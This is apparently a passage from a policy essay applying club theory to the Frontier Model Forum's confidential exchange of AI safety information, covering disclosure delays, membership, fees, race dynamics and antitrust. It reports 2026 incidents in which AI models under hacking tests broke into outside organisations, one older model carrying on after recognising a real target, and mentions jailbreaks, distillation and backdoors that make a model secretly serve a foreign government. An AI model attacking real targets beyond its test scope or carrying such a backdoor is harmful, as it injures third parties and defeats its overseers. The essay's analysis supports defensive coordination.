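With a delay of 30 days, members have a good reason to pay, and outsiders avoid 88% of the harm that permanent secrecy would cause them. But if the exchange needs only 100 from each member for this report, a delay of 10 days is enough. A longer delay would harm outsiders more and isn't needed to fund the work. Patents involve the same trade-off, because a longer patent rewards the inventor more but keeps other people from using the invention for longer.

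The compromise works only if the danger lasts longer than the delay. Publication can also help attackers. Suppose that once the flaw is public, attacks raise a firm's expected loss from 10 to 100 a day until it repairs the flaw. An outsider that hears after 30 days and needs 5 more for the repair loses 800, far less than the 3,000 it would lose if nobody published anything. If the repair takes more than 27 days, it loses more than 3,000. An exchange should therefore publish a repair before the full details, and leave slow firms time in between to install it. Near misses such as the open connection on the test machines need much less delay, since an account of one gives attackers little to use.

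The best delay also depends on how soon somebody else will find the flaw. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days before it publishes any other, down from 90. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a repair, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details, according to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic made these changes for the same reason the Linux kernel adopted its new rules, which is that AI has made it more likely for several people to find the same flaw.

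Members shouldn't decide for themselves how long to withhold each report when it comes in. Their advantage grows with every extra day, so they will usually find a reason to wait longer. A limit fixed in advance, like the linux-distros list's 14 days, or a decision by someone with no stake in the advantage, gives outsiders a date they can rely on.

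## What club theory implies for an exchange among frontier AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can easily afford its running costs, so sharing costs matters less to them than it does to Buchanan's swimmers. How much they trust one another matters more, because they compete for the same customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

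Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Lawyers and safety experts from the member firms spent about a year working out what competitors could tell one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the Forum took a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers.

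All six members signed the sharing agreement in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

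Members may use what they receive for nine purposes. Eight are detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, looking for weaknesses in their own systems, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, doing safety research and writing internal safety policies. The ninth is the safety-related parts of building a model, such as generating training examples that close a known gap. This use is probably the hardest to police, because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful.

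The Frontier Model Forum reported in May 2026 that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member firms. In February it had said that members also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer questions that could come from either a researcher or an attacker, and to build test questions of that kind. These claims are hard to judge because neither update gives the number of reports, how quickly they reached members, or an example of a fault that was repaired. The linux-distros list publishes the number of its reports and the length of its embargoes without revealing secrets, and the Forum could do the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also noted how few details were public.

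Under the membership criteria that the Frontier Model Forum published in 2024, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks and publish guidelines for dealing with them. It needs a review process that can delay or stop a model's release, and it must support outside testing. It must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

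The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders can pass the capability test. The safety criteria are stricter and keep out the developers that take the fewest precautions. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, INPO admits every operator and presses the careless ones to improve. The Forum's rule protects its members from firms that might leak shared information, but it also denies warnings to the firms most likely to have an accident.

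The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore what it can share with governments. It also wants to distribute tools and data that are too dangerous to publish.

### Copying by rivals

Some outsiders are trying to copy the members' models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when a rival does it on a large scale, against the terms of service. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that distillation passes on the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, anyone can use it for attacks. OpenAI and Google published accounts of such copying on 12 February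 2026, and Anthropic published one on 23 February.

Someone blocked from copying one developer's model can turn to another's, so members gain by telling each other which accounts to watch for. The agreement's category of threats seems to cover this, since it includes unauthorised access to models. But Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation, which suggests that members are unsure how much they may tell one another. Jailbreak reports mainly protect the public, whereas reports about copying also protect members' revenue. If competitors jointly decide which customers to refuse, a court may want to know whether their main aim was to protect the public or their revenue.

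### Two newer groups

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

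Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

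According to 李's fuller Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It was not yet settled who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of openly released models were not expected to face assessment in the first round.

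On 29 September a wider group met at the White House, including the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted voluntary controls and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices.

| Group | Companies | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Six members | Confidential sharing of flaws, threats and capabilities | Running since March 2025 |
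| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Announced September 2026 |
| White House accord | Includes Meta and xAI | Controls, audits and shared best practices | Voluntary, September 2026 |

A confidential exchange of safety information has some reason to be selective about its members, whereas a standards body has reason to cover every developer, because those that ignore a standard gain a cost advantage. If one organisation did both jobs, a firm it didn't trust with secrets might also lose its say over the rules. Members could be less candid too, since they would be confiding in the body that writes their reporting duties. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it would be sensible to keep the exchange and the standards body separate.

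### Are six members few enough?

In an exchange among six firms, workload causes little crowding. Each member has to read reports from only five others, and one person can probably keep up.

Leaks depend more on how many people read the pooled reports than on how many firms belong. If each of six members clears 25 employees to read the reports, and each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 13.9%. A seventh firm with 25 readers would raise it to 16.1%. But if all seven firms cleared only 20 readers each, there would be 140 readers and a 13.1% chance of a leak. The members can therefore admit another firm without increasing the risk by clearing fewer of their own staff.

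Lost competitive advantage is a larger worry for these companies. But a developer that has described a useful method to five rivals has already given up most of its lead, and telling a sixth probably reduces that lead by less than telling the first did. This is a reason for developers to keep such methods out of the exchange altogether, but only a weak reason to limit the exchange to six members.

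How candid the members are depends on who the seventh firm is. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has sued OpenAI, so OpenAI's lawyers would closely review any report that xAI could read. Adding a developer with no such dispute might hardly reduce the others' candour.

The coverage example from the discussion of club size, in which eight members did best, gives a rough idea of how much members must lose from each addition for six to be the best size. With the other numbers unchanged, every existing member must lose between 3.8 and 5.4 for each member added, on a scale where knowing every flaw is worth 100. The example assumed a loss of 2. Members who lose that much more from one extra reader must distrust each other a good deal, so their exchange would probably hold few valuable reports. A group of six that shares freely therefore has good reason to consider adding a seventh and an eighth member.

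### Who is outside

An accident at an outside firm harms the members most when the public and lawmakers treat all AI developers alike, as they seem to do. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By the end of September, most of them had accepted new controls and audits. OpenAI's accident was not the only cause, since other developers also had break-ins and several researchers had publicly warned about the industry's risks. Even so, firms whose models had not broken into anything faced the same demands as the rest.

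| Outside firm | How its accident would reach the members | What it could add | Main risk in telling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Through the same regulators and customers | Findings from its own large models | It is a direct rival |
| Leading Chinese developers | Through public fear, and less through American rules | Findings from openly released models | Export-control law, and copying of members' models |
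| Smaller developers, such as Canada's Cohere | Mainly through public trust | Few findings, but perhaps unusual ones | Security may be weaker |
| Testing firms, such as Irregular | Directly, because several members use them | A view across several developers | They already hold many clients' secrets |

xAI has the strongest claim to admission. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists it with Google and Microsoft among the companies that newly agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. If the government takes xAI's models seriously enough to test them, the members should expect to suffer from its mistakes. Whether it meets the Forum's safety criteria is a separate matter, and a warning about a shared fault is useful to it either way.

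In the earlier example of an outsider's accident, the members gained by giving a seventh firm their information for free. By the same reasoning, they would gain by giving Chinese developers information about preventing accidents, though they would have to leave out anything that would help someone copy or attack their models. American export-control law complicates sharing even this limited information, and Meserole asked for guidance on it as well as on antitrust.

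A testing firm that joins the exchange, unlike another developer, has little reason to want a developer's customers. It does have a reason to keep quiet about its own failures, because disclosing them could lose it contracts.

### What fees can and cannot do

The Frontier Model Forum is funded by member fees and does not disclose how much each member pays. Suppose the exchange costs $6 million a year, or $1 million for each of the six members. That is 0.002% of the budget of a member that spends $50 billion a year. A seventh member would save each of the others $143,000. If a leak would cost a member $1 billion, the newcomer would cancel this saving by raising the probability of a leak by one-seventieth of a percentage point. For firms of this size, the membership condition has almost nothing to do with sharing the bill. They should judge an applicant by what it knows and how well it keeps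 secrets.

The fee matters much more to the applicant. A small developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on a $1 million fee, and the Forum's 2024 criteria would commit it for three years. Tiered fees would solve this at very little cost to the other members. They could also waive the fee, since the exchange mostly needs the newcomer's reports and attention to warnings.

The exchange could also admit firms that never join the Forum. Meserole calls the sharing agreement a "side agreement" among members, so a firm could presumably sign something similar without paying for the Forum's research and workshops. The planned pilot with outsiders would work this way if it charged them only for the sharing.

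A member that contributes a costly finding receives no cash for it, and a bonus of a few hundred thousand dollars would not persuade a trillion-dollar company to share one. The Forum has distributed more than $10 million for security research and evaluations, and this may buy more information than rewards to members would, because university researchers and small security firms are short of money and have fewer secrets to protect.

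### What the Forum could ration

The Forum has little need to ration general warnings, but it does need to limit who holds a collection of working jailbreaks. Outside developers could still benefit if the Forum's staff ran the jailbreaks against their models and told them which ones worked. Each developer would then know which weaknesses to repair without holding the rest of the collection. The tests would take computing time and staff attention, so the Forum could charge for them or give them first to the developers whose models reach the most people. Project Glasswing gave out access in a similar order. The drawback for an outside developer is that the staff of an organisation funded by its rivals would learn where its model is weak. A written rule that members never see the results would be essential.

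Rules on permitted uses are a form of rationing, because they limit what a member may do with a report after reading it. They are hard to enforce because the other members see only the finished model.

### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

The break-ins of 2026, several of them traceable to Irregular's test machines, involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, four of the Forum's six members. An exchange among these firms exists to pass on news of this kind, so the break-ins show fairly well how useful membership might be.

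Anthropic's three break-ins between April and late July average about one every five weeks. If the other developers' tests went wrong equally often, which is only a guess, each week of earlier warning would have prevented about 0.2 break-ins per developer, or roughly 0.6 across three developers.

By this measure, the exchange could have saved little once Anthropic knew, because Irregular told its customers within about a week. A private report would have been more useful to a developer that used another testing firm.

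A warning in April would have been worth far more, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection by then. Pooling might still have led to earlier detection. If each of four developers had a 10% chance of noticing such a fault in any month, a developer on its own would wait ten months on average. If all four searched and the first to notice told the rest, the average wait would fall to 2.9 months. This works only if somebody is searching, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had told the members privately before it told the public, the others could have begun searching sooner.

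A report of the break-ins would also have revealed several things to rivals:

- the name of the testing firm
- which kinds of hacking test the developer ran, and how capable its models were at them
- that an older model had carried on after recognising a real target, which is embarrassing
- that the developer might owe damages to the organisations its models had entered

A first warning could have left out most of this. The message "Check whether Irregular's test machines can reach the internet" would have revealed little to rivals beyond the supplier's name. The developer could have had Forum staff pass it on the same day without naming the sender, and sent a full account once its lawyers had finished. Rivals might have guessed who sent it, but they could easily have been wrong, since four of the six members were affected.

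The agreement may not cover such a warning. Its vulnerabilities category covers flaws in models, but the fault was in a supplier's machines. Its threats category covers attacks on models, whereas here the models carried out the attack. A member could probably file the report under capabilities of concern, which include autonomy and hacking, but that would invite it to describe what it would rather keep private. A fourth category for faults in testing and in shared suppliers would make the harmless part of the report the easiest to send.

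### Three designs compared

The Forum could stay a closed group of six, add an outer tier that gets less information, and gets it slightly later, or publish each report after a delay. The best choice depends heavily on the kind of report.

Suppose twelve developers have the same fault and six belong to the exchange. Each week that a developer leaves the fault unrepaired causes 1 unit of expected harm to that developer and the public. One member finds the fault, and all six repair it within a week. An outsider that isn't told about the fault takes 20 weeks to find and repair it.

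The two columns differ in how useful the report is to attackers. The report of the open connection does not help them, and any outsider that learns of the problem repairs it within a week. The jailbreak takes an outsider three weeks to repair, and once attackers know of it, each week it remains unrepaired causes a loss of 15. In the tiered design, outsiders hear a week after the members, and each outsider has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak immediately. The published reports come out after four weeks.

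| Design | Total harm, open connection | Total harm, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Closed group of six | 126 | 126 |
| Six members, and an outer tier that hears a week later | 18 | 59 |
| Six members, and publication after four weeks | 36 | 300 |

Sharing with the outer tier works best for both reports. Publication is a good substitute in the case of the open connection, because it reaches firms the exchange has never heard of, but publishing the jailbreak does more than twice as much harm as keeping it secret. If the exchange tells the outer tier first, every member will have fixed the jailbreak by the fourth week, and publishing it then poses little danger to them. Developers outside both groups would still be exposed, so the exchange should look for them before it publishes.

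The table leaves out leaks by the six members, a risk in all three designs, and it assumes that members share just as much when outsiders are listening. If the finder tells nobody, total harm from the jailbreak is 221, so the tiered design still does better than the closed group as long as members share at least about 60% of such reports. But the members lose 6 in total when the finder shares and 101 when it doesn't, so if an outer tier led them to withhold even one report in ten, their expected loss would rise from 6 to 15.5. They would refuse the tier unless the outsiders' accidents also harmed them.

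The Forum could reduce this conflict by letting the contributor decide how widely to share each report, with the outer tier as the default. A firm that feared xAI could then withhold a single report from it, without withholding that report from every member or excluding xAI from all reports. The contributor might use this power to disadvantage a rival, so Forum staff should be able to warn everyone affected by a shared fault, without giving the report's details.

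### Could sharing speed up a race?

Critics of sharing worry that developers who know how to build safely will build faster. Some developers may be holding a model back because they think it is dangerous. Suppose a release would earn a developer 100 if all went well and cost it 900 if it caused a disaster, with a 20% chance of disaster. The expected result is a loss of 100, so the developer waits. If shared knowledge cuts the chance to 8%, the expected result is a gain of 20, so the developer releases the model and the public's risk rises from zero to 8%.

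The result reverses for a developer that bears less of the damage. If it would lose only 300 in a disaster, it expects to gain 20 even at the higher risk, so it releases the model with or without the shared information. Sharing then cuts the public's risk from 20% to 8%. Frontier developers release new models every few months, which suggests that most are in this position. A few releases do wait for safeguards, as when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and the objection has some force in those cases.

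A formal model of racing appeared in 2013, in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a paper that Felstead draws on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. For two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader's level of safety comes out as:

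safety = lead / enmity

Safety here is the chance that the winner causes no disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to its rival, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If the leader took any more care than this, its rival would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake.

The model takes the cost of safety as fixed, and an exchange might change that. Let k be the progress that a team gives up to be completely safe, which is 1 in the original. The same reasoning then gives:

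safety = lead / (k × enmity)

| What sharing does | Lead | k | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Halves the cost of safety | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Halves the lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Halves both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In this model, sharing makes a race safer if it reduces what a team gives up for safety by a larger proportion than it narrows the lead. A method for blocking jailbreaks without slowing the model down should meet this condition, but details of how a rival trained its best model would not. Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so an exchange with a category for capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

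The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release many AI systems and can lose customers over an accident, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would cut precautions. Felstead also infers from the model that hostility between teams makes a race more dangerous, and that cooperation may help by reducing hostility. Safety staff who help each other every week may be a little less afraid of the other's firm winning.

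### Findings that carry capability secrets

Rivals can learn from reports on dangerous capabilities how far ahead a developer is. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can carry out a whole cyberattack, for example, rivals learn roughly what that developer will be selling in three months. Developers have been careful about this. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models already available to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats a suggestion that antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out, though commercial secrecy would have been reason enough.

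Developers can delay a capability report until they release the model, when rivals can test it themselves. They can also report that a model has crossed a threshold without giving its score. CAISI, which tests some models before release, could warn other developers when an unreleased model shows a danger they should prepare for. As a government agency, CAISI has no competing model to sell, though it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

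Felstead thinks direct cooperation between two developers can go deeper than sharing through the Forum, with binding commitments and closer technical exchange. A pair is the smallest possible club, so a developer that leaks information to its partner's disadvantage is easy to identify. The Forum's six members could form 15 pairs, keep the most sensitive findings within them, and share only the flaws with the whole group. The danger is that good reports would gradually move to the pairs, leaving the whole group with only what nobody minds sharing.

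### Competition law

American law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. It judges most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing reports of flaws should normally fall under the rule of reason, but developers have had less official guidance lately. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the very end of the Biden administration, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They had already withdrawn healthcare statements that described "safety zones" for some kinds of information sharing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance.

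Firms can ask the agencies for an opinion in advance, but this often takes months, according to an article in Just Security. That is too slow for a problem like the open connection on the test machines, which needed a reply within days. Another law protects formal research ventures that notify the government, but quick, informal cooperation on safety rarely qualifies.

Felstead considers the risks that developers would restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or share competitively sensitive information. An exchange of flaws mainly raises the risk of sharing sensitive information, but it can also lead to restricted output if members begin to act together. After a warning like the one about Irregular, each developer may decide on its own to stop using a supplier's machines. If the six agreed to stop together, the supplier might call it a boycott. The safe course is for the exchange to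 circulate facts and for each member to decide alone how to respond.

A coordinated pause in development is the hardest case because it restricts output by design, however good the reason. A later article in Lawfare discusses one leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

Exclusion also raises competition concerns. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the large American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He was writing as the standards plan emerged, and who writes the rules is a somewhat different question from who may read warnings. But his charge is easier to believe if the same companies control the exchange. The Associated Press lost its case partly because its members could obstruct the admission of their own rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's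 operating board is made up of representatives from its member firms. If that board decides on applications, nearly every applicant will be judged by its competitors.

The Forum could address this with little effort. It already publishes criteria on safety and ability, which an outside panel could apply, giving written reasons for its decisions. Members could still object to an applicant on security grounds. An outer tier would also help, because a refused firm that still received urgent warnings would suffer less harm and have a weaker complaint.

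### Proposals for an exemption and an AI sharing centre

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff's office published in July, contains an antitrust exemption for cooperation between companies. Its definition of unauthorised access to AI includes stealing a model, planting malicious code in it and querying it systematically to copy its abilities. The bill would therefore address the point on which Meserole wanted more clarity. It also shows that an exemption may serve developers' own interests first, since copying is the threat that most directly costs them money.

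An article in Lawfare in March 2026 suggested either amending existing laws to protect safety cooperation or copying the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. It also said that the antitrust agencies could act without Congress by stating that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would be quicker than a new law, but a later administration could withdraw it, as happened to the 2000 guidelines. The cybersecurity law is also an uncertain model, because only a stopgap measure keeps its protections in force.

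Any antitrust exemption should cover only the sharing of safety information, not admission decisions or prices. Sharing benefits members and usually does little harm to outsiders. An exemption that also protected refusals to admit rivals would remove the main legal pressure on the exchange to admit a seventh firm.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. They are particularly concerned about sabotage, such as an attacker poisoning training data so that a model secretly serves a foreign government. Intelligence agencies may hear of such plots before any developer does, and an exchange limited to companies would lack that information.

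Other specialists favour better sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research and held a workshop to rank possible projects. Systems for sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular. The paper discloses this and lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, which don't include information sharing.

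Meserole would rather strengthen the existing channels than build a new institution, arguing that trusted relationships work faster. He heads one of those channels and so has an interest in this view, but the argument fits the evidence on candour. Members would have to assume that a government centre might release their reports under public-records law, and Meserole asked Congress to clarify whether it could. Government funding can also end, as it did for MS-ISAC in 2025.

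A centre could still do things that six developers can't do among themselves, such as warning hospitals and water companies that use AI models, taking reports from organisations attacked by a model, and receiving classified intelligence. It would need many members, since most of its value would come from reaching firms that build no models, and it could rely on warnings that remain just as useful when widely shared. The Forum's exchange could pass each finding to the centre as soon as its own members had made their repairs. The centre would send out the repair and leave the details of the attack with the developers.
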